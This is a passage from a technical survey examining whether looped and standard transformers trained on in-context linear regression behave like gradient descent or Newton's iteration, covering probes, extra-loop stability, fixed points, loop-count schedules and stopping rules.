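A stricter test uses the covariance $S$ of the examples. After $t$ steps from $w_0=0$, each solver leaves a fraction $p_t(\lambda)$ of the error along an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. For gradient descent $p_t(\lambda)=(1-\eta\lambda)^t$, and for Newton's iteration started at $\eta I$ it is $(1-\eta\lambda)^{2^t}$. To measure this fraction in a trained network, one can run it on many queries with the same examples and fit a weight vector $\hat w_t$ to its predictions after loop $t$. For noiseless data and an eigenvector $v$,

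$$p_t(\lambda)=1-\frac{v^\top\hat w_t}{v^\top w^*}$$

If the network's predictions are not linear in the query, no single weight vector reproduces them, so the network is not running any of these solvers exactly.

The model's convergence rate should also match the optimizer's. Zhang and colleagues count the loops until the output stops changing, and identify the mechanism from how that count grows with input length. In regression, the condition number $\kappa$ could replace input length, since the number of loops needed grows like $\kappa$ for gradient descent, $\sqrt\kappa$ for momentum and $\log\kappa$ for Newton's iteration.

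Finally, the hidden state should contain the solver's current estimate in some form, and later loops should use it. A probe can test whether the estimate is there, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as activation patching.

### Probing the loops

Yang and colleagues trained probes on the state after every loop of a looped model with $L=30$ and $T=15$, and after every layer of a standard model. They trained the probes to predict two 20-dimensional vectors, $X^\top y$ (which they call the gradient component) and the least squares solution $w_{\text{ols}}$.

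Each probe takes a weighted average of the state over all positions in the prompt, using learned weights that are the same for every prompt. A two-layer network with 64 hidden units then maps this average to the target. Each loop or layer has a separate probe for each number of examples. The reported error is averaged over the numbers of examples and divided by the dimension.

In the looped model, the probe error fell steadily from loop to loop for both targets. In the standard model, the error was lowest around layer 10 and higher in the last layers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the standard model shifts to other statistics late in its computation, while the looped model keeps refining the same ones.

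The training losses may explain part of this contrast. The looped model is trained to produce the right label after each of loops 16 to 30 through one shared output map, so its state has to keep the relevant information in a stable form. The standard model's loss applies only to its last layer, so once the earlier layers have computed a prediction, later layers can overwrite the information used to compute it.

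### What the probes cannot show

Neither target distinguishes one solver from another, because every convergent solver uses $X^\top y$ and ends at $w_{\text{ols}}$. The gradient is proportional to $X^\top y$ only at the first step. After that it is proportional to $X^\top(Xw_t-y)$, which changes with every loop. Probing for the intermediate estimates $w_t$ of gradient descent and of Newton's iteration would be more informative, because these differ until both have converged.

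The two targets also overlap, because with isotropic inputs a multiple of $X^\top y$ is a rough estimate of the true weights. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the best multiple, which is equivalent to the best single gradient step, removes about two thirds of the squared error. A probe could therefore recover a good part of $w_{\text{ols}}$ from a network that had computed only $X^\top y$.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the probes used information about the prompt's weights by training control probes on prompts in which every true weight was 1, then testing them on prompts with random weights. The original probes had lower errors than the best control probe, so they use information that depends on $w$.

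For $w_{\text{ols}}$, however, the control is easy to beat. With at least 20 noiseless examples, the least squares solution on the control prompts is always a vector of ones, so a probe can fit them perfectly by outputting ones regardless of the state. On random weights, this constant answer has an expected error of 2 per coordinate, compared with 1 for always answering zero. A stricter control would train the same probe on the states of an untrained network.

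A block can also fail this probe even if it runs gradient descent exactly. In the linear-attention construction, the labelled positions hold the inputs $x_i$ and the residuals $y_i-w_t^\top x_i$, and the state never contains $w_t$. Averaging over positions leaves one averaged input and one averaged residual, which give a single equation for 20 unknown weights. As the solver converges, the residuals go to zero, and the average comes to depend on the labels only through the query's entry. The falling probe errors suggest that the trained block stores its information differently from the construction, but they do not show which update it applies.

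### Twenty loops for eight layers

A one-layer looped model needed roughly 20 loops to match eight layers of a standard transformer. If both ran the same algorithm at one step per layer, eight loops would have been enough. Yang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the two models learn different representations at each step.

Separate weights could account for the whole difference even if every layer took only a gradient step, because they let each layer use a different step size. At these prompts' condition number of about 34, eight steps with the best unequal (Chebyshev) step sizes reduce the error in the slowest direction to 12% of its initial value, while equal steps need about 35 iterations. Each standard layer may also reduce the error more than a single gradient step would.

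The training settings also matter. With $L=30$ and $T=15$, the final loss covers only loops 16 to 30, so it does not reward accuracy at loop 8. Zhang and colleagues trained looped models on a different task, computing running products in a mathematical group. Their models solved a constant number of positions per loop. Over an eightfold range, that number closely followed the training length divided by the number of training loops, which is the minimum speed needed to finish.

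A looped model trained with 12 loops was less accurate than the 12-layer standard model, so loose training settings cannot fully explain the regression result. Sharing weights evidently reduces accuracy too. The ratio of 20 loops to eight layers still comes from only one training setup, and training looped models with $L=8$ would show how much of it is due to the loss window.

### Standard layers and Newton's iteration

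Fu and colleagues compared a standard model with known solvers layer by layer. They used the 12-layer GPT-2 model and the training setup of Garg and colleagues. They froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer, which gave 12 successive predictions for every query.

They then compared the model's predictions with a solver's. For each prompt, they collected the prediction errors for every number of examples into one vector, then computed the cosine similarity between the model's error vector and the solver's. For each layer, they found the number of solver steps that gave the highest similarity. They repeated the comparison using weight vectors fitted to the predictions and saw the same trends.

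Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more updates of Newton's iteration. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers essentially computed least squares, so the comparison cannot distinguish the two methods there.

The pattern held on badly conditioned data. Half of the covariance eigenvalues were 100 and the other half were 1, and each prompt had new random eigenvectors, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for the poor conditioning. The model's final performance was close to that of 21 Newton updates, as it was for isotropic inputs. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge.

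These results make plain gradient descent with one step per layer very unlikely. They are also evidence against faster first-order methods, because conjugate gradient, which chooses its coefficients separately for each prompt, converged more slowly than the transformer's layers. But BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, matched the layers about as well as Newton's iteration did. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the model approximates some second-order method.

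The paper's construction does not explain the trained model's speed. It would fit only four Newton updates into 12 layers, but the trained model's predictions are similar to those after about 21 updates. The model must reach them in some other way, perhaps one that works only on data like its training data.

Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the errors, so two methods can score highly even if one is consistently further from the answer. The separate comparison of convergence rates partly makes up for this. Convergence speeds up in the middle layers, as it does in Newton's iteration, then slows down near the end. Fu and colleagues suggest that training does little to make the last layers more precise once the error is already tiny.

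### Comparisons on looped models

Von Oswald and colleagues directly compared a looped model's steps with those of gradient descent, but their model used linear attention and only two loops. The trained model had a lower error than two steps of plain gradient descent, and its predictions matched that method less closely than a single-layer model's had. The match was perfect again with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. They could also interpolate between the trained weights and hand-written GD++ weights.

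In the closest experiment with softmax attention, Gao and colleagues compared AlgoFormer, which has two extra layers outside the loop, with gradient descent and Newton's iteration. On noiseless data, AlgoFormer's average error was lower than both at first, but Newton's iteration later reached a lower error.

Part of that early lead comes from starting Newton's iteration at a multiple of $S$, which is very small in flat directions. At a condition number of 34, the first nine or ten updates mostly enlarge the estimate in those directions.

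AlgoFormer also did better than both solvers on noisy labels. Gao and colleagues partly attribute this to noise slowing Newton's convergence, but Newton's iteration estimates the inverse of $S$ without using the labels, so label noise cannot slow it. A simpler explanation is that least squares is no longer the best estimator when labels are noisy, and a trained model can learn to shrink its estimates as ridge regression does.

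The table shows which comparisons researchers appear to have published.

| Comparison with a solver | Standard, softmax | Looped, linear attention | Looped, softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error after each step | Yes | Yes | Yes, with two extra layers |
| Predictions on the same prompts, step by step | Yes | Two loops only | No |
| Convergence at $\kappa=100$ | Yes | No | No |
| Probe for the final solution | Yes | No | Yes |
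| Probe for the solver's intermediate estimates | No | No | No |

Some arithmetic can narrow the possibilities for the looped softmax model. Take prompts with isotropic inputs, no noise and as many examples as dimensions, in the limit of many dimensions. With the best step size, which is 0.5, gradient descent leaves this share of the initial squared error after $t$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{4^t}\binom{2t}{t}$$

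For 20 steps that is 12.5%. Among all methods that multiply by $S$ once per loop and use coefficients fixed in advance, including momentum and Chebyshev steps, the best leaves $1/(t+1)$, or 4.8% after 20 loops.

Garg and colleagues' standard model had an error of about 2% on prompts with 20 examples in 20 dimensions. Yang and colleagues report that their looped model, trained with 20 loops, performs as well as a standard model. If that holds for prompts of this length, the looped model's block does more per loop than one gradient step with fixed coefficients. The block might adapt its coefficients to the prompt, or multiply by $S$ several times in one loop. Prompts with 40 examples are much less useful for testing this, because 20 ordinary gradient steps already reduce the error to about 0.2%.

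### The error floor

AlgoFormer has an error of around 0.001, and Yang and colleagues likewise describe their own looped models' solutions as having "an inherent error floor".

A small, systematic mistake in every update is enough to produce such a floor. Suppose that a loop multiplies the error in some direction by $\rho$ and then adds a constant mistake $\epsilon$:

$$e_{t+1}=\rho\,e_t+\epsilon$$

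If each loop multiplies the error by $\rho$ and adds a mistake of size $\epsilon$, the error settles at $\epsilon/(1-\rho)$ instead of zero. In the slowest direction at a condition number of 34, the best single step size gives $\rho\approx0.943$, so the final error is about 17 times the mistake made in each loop. A squared error of 0.001 in that direction could come from a mistake of about 0.002 per loop. An error that levels off above zero therefore rules out exact gradient descent but is compatible with a slightly inaccurate version.

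Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested whether extra depth removes the error floor. They trained standard transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. At first the error fell faster per layer than gradient descent's did per step, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Then it stalled near $10^{-8}$, with almost no difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent kept improving until it reached machine precision, the limit set by rounding errors, where its error was nearly a million times lower.

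They also tested for linearity in the labels, a property shared by all the textbook solvers, including least squares, gradient descent and Newton's iteration. Multiplying the labels by ten multiplies these solvers' predictions by ten and their squared error by 100. In a 12-layer transformer, the squared error grew by a factor of about $10^8$. Whatever procedure that model runs, it resembles these solvers only near the label sizes in its training data.

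### Why softmax attention loses precision

Gradient descent and Newton's iteration need only three operations: copying numbers between positions, applying linear maps and multiplying numbers. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on each operation separately. Two-layer models learned copying and linear maps to an error of about $10^{-8}$, but even eight-layer models only reached an error of about $10^{-6}$ on multiplication.

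They prove that one layer of single-head softmax attention cannot square its inputs exactly for all inputs. Without a feed-forward part, the layer outputs a weighted average of the values, which grows at most linearly with the inputs, while a square grows faster. Such a layer can approximate products over a limited range, which is enough for a fixed training distribution.

The polynomial layers in their remedy are linear attention and BaseConv. BaseConv makes two transformed copies of its input, mixes one of them across positions, and multiplies the two elementwise. With hand-set weights, a deep BaseConv network ran gradient descent to an error of about $10^{-13}$. But when they trained BaseConv on the ordinary regression task, it did no better than a standard transformer.

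They therefore made the task easier by giving the network a current estimate $w$ along with the examples and training it to output the gradient at that point. Even on this task, ordinary training stalled because the randomness of small training batches obscured the gradient of the training loss once the loss was very small.

To detect this, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the weight updates computed from different batches. Their training schedule lowers the learning rate to refine the weights when the updates point in similar directions, and raises it to move training out of the region where it is stuck when they don't. They also averaged successive weight updates, which reduced the final error by a factor of up to 100,000.

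With this recipe, three-layer networks learned the gradient to an error of about $10^{-13}$. They solved regression problems to an error between $10^{-13}$ and $10^{-12}$ when placed inside a hand-written gradient descent loop. However, learning four steps at once raised the error to $10^{-10}$, and deeper networks could not train stably without normalization layers, which reduced precision. In the version with linear attention, the repeated estimates eventually diverged.

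Models can learn precise repeated steps when researchers supply the loop, the intermediate estimates and the target for every step. BaseConv can represent gradient descent almost perfectly but still stalls when trained on the ordinary task, so stalling at a floor does not show that a model's learned steps are unlike gradient descent.

### Equal errors, different calculations

In the opposite case, a model reaches the same error as a solver but calculates the answer differently. A likely example is the two-layer linear-attention model from Hagiwara (2026), *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, which matched the error of four gradient descent steps. Hagiwara trained it ten times to fit straight lines through 50 noisy points.

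The least squares slope is $C/V$, where $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the labels. In Hagiwara's hand-built version of the model, the first layer subtracts the means from the data. The second layer computes a vector whose large entries are $V$ and $-V$ and whose much smaller entries are proportional to $C$. Layer normalization divides the vector by its standard deviation, which is about $V/\sqrt2$, so the small entries become proportional to $C/V$. The model therefore gets the slope from one division instead of approaching it in successive steps.

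To test whether a trained model does this, Hagiwara compared $1/V$ with the reciprocal of that standard deviation over 1,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.97 in the best run and 0.99 in another, which supports the closed-form interpretation for those two. In the other eight runs, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.82. One of these eight had a correlation of only 0.35 but a low error of 0.000095, so models with the same architecture and similar accuracy may use different mechanisms.

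The near-tie with gradient descent depends on the data and the step size. The inputs have a variance of about 1, and a gradient step tuned for that value multiplies the error in the slope by $1-V$, which is typically about 0.2 in size, so four steps nearly eliminate the error. With a step size 20% smaller, the error was seven times larger. On a prompt with $V=3$, each tuned step would double the size of the error, making it 16 times larger after four steps, while the formula $C/V$ would still be right. A few such prompts would distinguish the two explanations much better than another thousand from the training distribution.

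A looped model can also reach the same answer in different ways on different inputs. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports this for a two-layer block, looped eight times, that follows eight links through a graph. The readout advanced mainly one link per loop on some walks and mainly two on others, although the weights were the same. If a regression block's pace also varied between prompts, its average error curve could look like a solver's even if the block followed that solver on few individual prompts. The model's iterations therefore have to be compared with the solver's steps on individual prompts, and nobody seems to have done this yet for a looped softmax model.

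## What happens when the block is run for more loops than in training?

Gradient descent with a suitable step size can run for any number of steps, because its error keeps falling until the algorithm converges. The training loss of a looped transformer only covers loops up to $L$, so it doesn't directly constrain what the block does afterwards. To test this, one keeps the weights fixed and runs the block for $t>L$ loops.

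A block may converge, meaning its outputs stop changing, on a wrong answer. Even if it converges to the right answer on familiar prompts, extra loops may not improve its answers on harder ones. Experiments often measure only convergence, only accuracy on familiar prompts, or only improvement on harder prompts.

### Errors beyond the last training loop

Yang and colleagues plotted the error on linear functions after each test loop for every setting in their search over $L$ (12 to 50) and the loss window $T$ (5 to 15). With a small $L$, the error could fall during the training loops and rise after them. With a larger $L$, it levelled off and stayed level past the last training loop.

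Whether the model diverges also depends on the window $T$. At $L=20$, it diverged with $T=10$ but not with $T=15$. A larger $L$ slows convergence, but this effect levels off. With $T=15$, models trained with 40 and 50 loops converged at about the same rate.

Yang and colleagues write that their models consistently settle on a fixed point before loop $L$. In some settings, however, the predictions later diverge, which could not happen if the models had reached a fixed point that attracts nearby states. An error curve that flattens before loop $L$ is therefore weak evidence that the block has converged.

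The settings needed to prevent divergence depend on the function class. With $T=10$ and $L=20$, the model diverged on dense linear functions but converged on sparse ones. For each class, Yang and colleagues chose the smallest values that prevented divergence in their search. They computed confidence intervals by resampling test prompts, which does not measure variation between training runs. A second run at $L=20$ might therefore move the boundary between $T=10$ and $T=15$.

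They also trained a model without input injection. Its error rose quickly once it passed the last training loop.

### The condition for extra loops to help

The error recursion of the linear-attention construction shows exactly when more loops help. Along an eigenvector of $AS$ with eigenvalue $\beta$, where $S=XX^\top/n$, each loop multiplies the error by $1-\beta$, so the error shrinks only if

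$$0<\beta<2$$

When $\beta$ is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots, so the error changes sign but still shrinks. When $\beta$ is above 2, the step overshoots by more than the original error. A negative $\beta$ moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

In terms of these eigenvalues, the average squared error that Gatmiry and colleagues derive for a given covariance is, after $t$ loops:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(1-\beta_i)^{2t}$$

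If one eigenvalue lies outside the range, its term eventually dominates this sum. The total error may still fall at first, while the other terms shrink faster than that one grows.

### Why a small number of training loops is risky

The following illustration has one-dimensional prompts and a block with a single adjustable number $a$. The curvature $\lambda$, which is the only eigenvalue of $S$, is 0.5 in 99.9% of tasks and 2 in the remaining 0.1%. Training minimises the average loss after loop $L$:

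$$\ell_L(a)=0.999\,(1-0.5a)^{2L}+0.001\,(1-2a)^{2L}$$

With $L=1$, the average loss is lowest at $a\approx1.98$. At this value, one loop removes almost all the error in a common task but multiplies the error in a rare task by −2.95. The loss is still lowest there because the rare tasks add only 0.0087 to it.

With $L=10$, the same factor would be raised to the twentieth power in the loss, giving about 2.5 billion. The minimum of the loss so moves to $a\approx0.88$, where each loop multiplies the rare task's error by −0.75. Both kinds of task now converge, though the common ones take several loops.

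| Training loops $L$ | Learned $a$ | Rare task's factor | Loss at $t=1$ | $t=4$ | $t=10$ | $t=20$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.98 | −2.95 | 0.0089 | 5.8 | 2.5 × 10⁶ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 1.03 | −1.06 | 0.23 | 0.0047 | 0.0035 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.88 | −0.75 | 0.32 | 0.010 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The block trained with four loops is unstable, but its loss rises so slowly that the instability is hard to see. The average loss is lowest at loop 6 and does not exceed 1, the loss from always answering zero, until loop 56. On a plot that ends at loop 20 with a loss axis up to 1, the curve would look flat.

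Five training loops are enough for stability in this example. More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the tasks is steep, the best block is stable when $p>1/(1+2^{2L+1})$. This threshold is one task in nine for $L=1$ and about one in two million for $L=10$.

Gatmiry and colleagues use the same mechanism in a theorem about looped models. They assume that in every direction, the training covariances come close to the steepest allowed value with probability at least $\epsilon$. A cautious choice of $A$ already keeps the loss at or below $d$, so at the minimum any factor $f$ that occurs with probability $\epsilon$ must satisfy $\epsilon f^{2L}\le d$, or

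$$|f|\le(d/\epsilon)^{1/(2L)}$$

For $d=1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound is 1.41 at $L=10$ and 1.04 at $L=100$. It approaches 1 from above as $L$ grows, so by itself it never proves that the block is stable on the steepest training tasks. The paper's guarantee therefore covers only somewhat less steep covariances.

The illustration does not explain the effect of the window $T$. If training with $L=10$ scores all ten loops equally, $a$ rises from 0.88 to 1.05 and the rare task diverges, because scoring the early loops rewards fast progress on common tasks. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, however, a wider window removed the divergence at $L=20$. This may be because their block has 256 numbers at each position, so its prediction can pass through the right answer near loop $L$ and keep moving. A wide window penalises that drift, which the illustration's block has little freedom to learn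 because it has only one adjustable number.

Whether extra loops can solve harder prompts depends on what makes those prompts hard. On a task with curvature 0.05, ten times flatter than any in training, the block with $a\approx0.88$ leaves 64% of the error after ten loops and about 1% after a hundred. On a task with curvature 3, each loop multiplies the error by −1.63, so the error grows with every extra loop.

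### Monotone loss and equal weights

Gatmiry and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to support looping. If a stack of restricted linear-attention layers with matrices $A^{(1)},\ldots,A^{(L)}$ has a loss that is monotone in depth for every covariance, then all the matrices are equal. They add that a looped model's loss is monotone from some loop onwards, and that this loop depends on the covariance. They suggest that looped models therefore suit early exit, or stopping sooner on easier inputs.

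The proof uses a covariance concentrated in one direction $v$. Layer $i$ multiplies the error in that direction by $1-\gamma_i$, where $\gamma_i$ is proportional to $v^\top A^{(i)}v$ and grows with the scale of the inputs. If two layers have different values of $\gamma$, the inputs can be scaled so that one value is just below 2, where the layer lowers the loss, and the other is just above 2, where the layer raises it.

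Gatmiry and colleagues describe their result in the text as one about decreasing error, but "monotone" in the theorem also includes increasing. Their proof for looped models covers the case $|1-\beta|>1$ by showing that the loss eventually rises with every loop. For example, a model for which $AS$ has eigenvalues 0.5 and 2.1 satisfies the theorem, even though its loss goes from 2 to 1.46, then to 1.53 and 1.79, and continues to grow.

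If we require the loss to decrease for every covariance, no useful block qualifies, because large enough inputs raise any positive $\gamma$ above 2. If we require this only for covariances in a bounded range, some blocks qualify, but their weights no longer have to be equal. For example, when the eigenvalues of $S$ are between 0.5 and 2, layers with step sizes 0.5 and 0.8 both shrink the error in every direction.

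The proof also fails for negative $\gamma$, for which a layer always raises the loss. For example, two layers with $A^{(1)}=-I$ and $A^{(2)}=-2I$ have different weights, yet the loss rises with depth for every covariance. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, such as positive definite matrices. Even with that assumption, it is no reason to expect a looped model to improve with more loops, which requires the eigenvalues of $AS$ to lie in the right range.

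### Fixed points of a nonlinear block

Near a fixed point, any smooth block acts on small deviations approximately as a linear map, even a block with softmax attention and a feed-forward layer, which has no matrix $AS$. This map is the block's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. Small deviations shrink to zero if the spectral radius of $J$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. In the regression recursion, the Jacobian for the weight error is $I-AS$, and the condition is again $0<\beta<2$.

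*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) applies this analysis to the choice of architecture. Its experiments use chess, sudoku and prefix sums (running totals over a string of bits), not regression. The paper shows that, under a mild assumption, the fixed points of a block without input injection are isolated from one another for almost all weights. A prompt can then only select among these points, which the weights already determine. This suits regression poorly because the answer varies continuously with the data.

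With input injection, the fixed point can move smoothly as the prompt changes. If $x^*$ is the fixed point of $x\leftarrow f(x,p)$ for a prompt $p$, and the spectral radius of $J$ is below 1, then

$$\frac{dx^*}{dp}=(I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial p}$$

In one dimension, repeating the update $x\leftarrow0.5x$ brings $x$ to zero from any starting state. Repeating $x\leftarrow0.5(x+p)$ brings $x$ to $p$, which agrees with the formula, where the coefficient of $p$ is $(1-0.5)^{-1}\cdot0.5=1$.

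The linear-attention construction works for any number of loops without input injection. Its weights leave the stored inputs exactly unchanged, so it has a fixed point for every set of inputs and is one of the exceptions that the assumption excludes. Training a full block is unlikely to produce such exact copying. If each loop enlarged the stored inputs by 1%, they would be 22% larger after 20 loops and 2.7 times as large after 100. The curvature grows with the square of the inputs, so a step size that was safe at first would become too large. This may be why Yang and colleagues' model without injection failed, although they did not examine its state.

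In Labovich's experiments, injection clearly mattered when the input length changed. On prefix sums, with 32 bits in training and 512 in testing, no model without injection solved any test cases. Outer normalization, which normalizes the state at the end of each loop, improved the best accuracy by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

On sudoku, the Jacobian's spectral radius was below 1 at every state that converged under outer normalization. When Labovich removed the normalization's contribution from the Jacobian at those states, the radius rose substantially. So the normalization helps both by keeping the numbers bounded and by making the map contract.

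The local analysis shows that states close to a fixed point will approach it. It does not show that the starting state is close enough, or that the fixed point is the right answer. Labovich therefore presents the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for extra loops to be reliable.

### A useful window with two ends

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case where extra loops first help and then do harm. The task is graph connectivity rather than regression. Given the edges of a graph with $N$ vertices, the model has to decide for every pair of vertices whether a path joins them.

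The input is a matrix $G$ that averages values over neighbouring vertices, so its powers spread information further along the edges. The block consists of linear attention and a normalization that makes each row sum to 1. Each loop cubes the matrix, which means that $t$ loops carry out $3^t$ averaging steps. For a symmetric distribution of training graphs and a symmetric starting point, training reduces to finding one number $\gamma$, and the state after $t$ loops is

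$$H_t=E+\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\big(G^{3^t}-E\big)$$

Every entry of $E$ is $1/N$, so $E$ resembles the matrix of a fully connected graph. With $\gamma=1$, the block would compute the exact power of $G$. But the information does not spread completely in the $L$ loops used in training, and shrinking the state slightly towards $E$ reduces the remaining squared error. Training therefore produces a $\gamma$ just below 1.

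This bias does little harm at loop $L$, but it compounds with further loops. If the model runs too few loops at test time, information doesn't travel the full length of a long path. If it runs too many, the state approaches $E$ and the model predicts connections between separate parts of the graph.

In one example, a block trained with three loops on paths of four vertices solved two separate 16-vertex paths exactly after six loops, but failed with fewer or more. For these graphs and a block at the three-loop training optimum, the paper's formulas guarantee success with 6 to 10 loops. Training with four loops would extend the guaranteed range to 6 to 27. Training with two would leave no guaranteed range, because false connections would appear before the information had spread far enough.

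In another test, on random graphs, models were trained with two, three and four loops. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of test loops increased. Training with more loops widened the useful range of test loops, which was wider in practice than the guaranteed range.

Training with more loops helps only if the model can still learn. From a starting value of $\gamma\approx0.96$, models with up to four loops reached the optimum, while models with six or eight stayed close to their initial loss for the same amount of computation. The gradient contains $\gamma$ raised to a power that grows like $3^L$, where $L$ is the number of loops, so it almost vanishes when $L$ is large. Starting closer to $\gamma=1$ removed most of the difficulty, although such a model already performs better before training.

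In the regression construction, any $A$ that satisfies the eigenvalue condition leads to the least squares solution, so a poor choice among these only affects how fast the loops converge. In the connectivity model, a slightly wrong $\gamma$ changes the final result. A softmax model trained on regression probably falls between these two cases, since its error stops falling before it reaches zero but can then stay level for many loops.

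### Varying the number of loops during training

If a block is accurate only near the number of loops used in training, one possible remedy is to vary that number during training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* tests this on four sequence tasks, none of them regression. The training inputs had fewer than 20 symbols, and the test inputs had 20 to 60.

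The paper compares four ways to set the number of loops: a fixed 20, the input length $n$, a random number within 5 of $n$, and a learned rule. The learned rule, RL-Halting, outputs a probability of stopping at each loop. In training, it samples one stopping point per example, and its reward is the negative of the prediction loss at that point.

The table gives results for binary addition and for copying a sequence. "Best loop" is the average accuracy when the experimenter uses the correct answer to pick the best loop count for each example. "Spread" is the standard deviation of that accuracy across training runs, and "gap" is the accuracy lost when the model uses its own stopping rule instead. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

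| Loops in training | Addition: best loop | Spread | Gap | Copying: best loop | Spread | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 34.2 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 62.3 | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| $n$ | 22.1 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 68.7 | 13.2 | 24.9 |
| $n\pm5$, random | 30.9 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 55.9 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| RL-Halting | 45.0 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 43.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Models trained with a fixed loop count often reach the right answer at some loop and then change to a wrong one, which explains their large gaps. Training with random loop counts nearly closes the gap, because the model has to give the same answer at several neighbouring loops. RL-Halting also raised accuracy on addition, but on copying its models were the least accurate, even though they were the most consistent between runs. So a training method can make predictions stable without making the model better at longer inputs.

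Another experiment in the paper averaged the training loss over several loop counts instead of sampling one, and this also reduced the differences between runs. Yang and colleagues' loss window averages the loss in a similar way, so it may have made their regression models more consistent too. Testing this would require training many models with and without the window.

*Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (Kolokolov, 2026) varies the loop count in small language models. The main comparison uses models without input injection that have six blocks, each run several times before the next one starts. Adjustable gates scale the updates on every pass after the first. The table gives the validation loss in nats (lower is better).

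| Passes in training | 1 test pass | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 2 | 4.956 | 2.919 | 3.011 | 3.140 | 3.749 | not measured |
| Random, 1 to 6 | 3.001 | 2.932 | 2.918 | 2.916 | 2.921 | 2.932 |
| Random, 2 to 4 | 4.602 | 2.927 | 2.909 | 2.911 | 2.926 | 2.947 |

A model trained with a fixed number of passes works well only at that number. Training with either random schedule prevents most of the deterioration, even at eight passes, but neither model gains much from running more passes than it was trained on.

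Both random schedules produce this stability, but with different gate values. When training used 1 to 6 passes, the gates fell to between about 0.1 and 0.5, so the later passes made only small corrections. When it used 2 to 4, most gates stayed higher. Kolokolov concludes that the minimum number of passes explains the difference, because a model that must sometimes produce an answer after one pass has to do most of the computation in that pass. This is plausible, but the maximum also differed between the schedules. Training with 2 to 6 passes would separate the effect of the minimum from that of the maximum.

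Scoring early loops had a similar but worse effect in the regression illustration. Scoring the first loop raised the step size $a$. The block has no gate to weaken later loops, so it repeated the larger step and diverged on the rare task. Yang and colleagues' window leaves out the first five loops at $L=20$ and $T=15$, so at the end of training it doesn't reward a good answer after one loop.

### Deciding when to stop

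A common stopping rule ends the computation when the hidden state changes little from one pass to the next. Kolokolov's model, trained with two passes, shows how this rule can fail. Beyond the second pass, each change in the hidden state's direction was 0.6 to 0.8 times the size of the previous one. The state's length grew by about 9% per pass, but the later layers normalise the state, so only its direction affects them. By this measure the model was converging, but its loss rose from 2.92 to 4.06 at pass six in one run and to 3.43 in another.

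A stopping rule based on the length of each step would never end the loop, because the growing state keeps the steps large. A rule based on direction would end it at pass four or five, after the predictions had become worse. Kolokolov recommends monitoring the output instead, for example with the KL divergence between successive predictions, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change.

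Kolokolov's measurements cast doubt on this recommendation. In the model trained with a fixed number of passes, the divergence (averaged over the six blocks) was 0.038, 0.028 and 0.021 at passes three, four and five. In the model trained with 2 to 4 passes, it was 0.045, 0.027 and 0.018. These values are nearly the same, although the first model was getting worse and the second was not. A small change in the output shows that the prediction is settling, but not whether it is right.

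For regression there is a better signal, because the prompt contains labels to check against. Gatmiry and colleagues show that in the linear-attention construction, with noiseless labels and an invertible $XX^\top$, the size of the residuals $r=y-X^\top w_t$ limits the error on the query:

$$|\hat y_t-y_q|\le\|r\|\,\sqrt{x_q^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}x_q}$$

where $y_q$ is the query's true label. (The theorem as printed has $XX^\top$ in place of its inverse, but the proof uses the inverse.) In the earlier two-point example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the query (1, 1), the residuals after three loops are 0.42 and 0. The bound is 0.47 and the actual error is 0.42.

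This stopping rule measures how well the current weights fit the labels, so a block that settles on wrong weights does not trigger it. It can fail when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because the residuals can vanish while the prediction for the query is still wrong. With noisy labels, the residuals never reach zero, so the rule may never stop the loop.

Yang and colleagues' trained block does not store residuals in a known place, but its predictions for the labelled examples could be used instead, since each prediction uses only the examples before it. After every loop, one could compare these predictions with the labels in the prompt and stop at the loop where the error on the later examples is lowest. This would work with noisy labels and detect divergence, with almost no extra computation. Nobody seems to have tried it on a looped regression model.

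## Does the learned procedure work on data unlike its training data?

Gradient descent finds the least squares solution for any input covariance if its step size is small enough for the steepest direction. A network that has only fitted its training prompts may not work on others. To tell whether a network has learned an algorithm or a shortcut, researchers keep its weights fixed and test it on data unlike its training data. A failure on such data is hard to interpret, because a block that runs gradient descent also fails on some covariances when the step size fixed in its weights doesn't suit them.

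### Eight changes to the prompt

Yang and colleagues trained a looped model and standard models of different depths on their usual Gaussian prompts. Following Garg and colleagues' tests, they then changed one property of the test prompts at a time and compared the models' performance.

| Change at test time | Looped model compared with standard models |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs with a skewed covariance | Better than 12 layers |
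| Inputs confined to a 10-dimensional subspace | Like a deep model |
| Examples and query in different orthants (regions where each coordinate keeps its sign) | Like a deep model |
| Noisy labels | Lower error peak than 12 layers, like 4 layers |
| Inputs multiplied by 2 or 3 | Like 4 layers at 2, worse than 12 layers at 3 |
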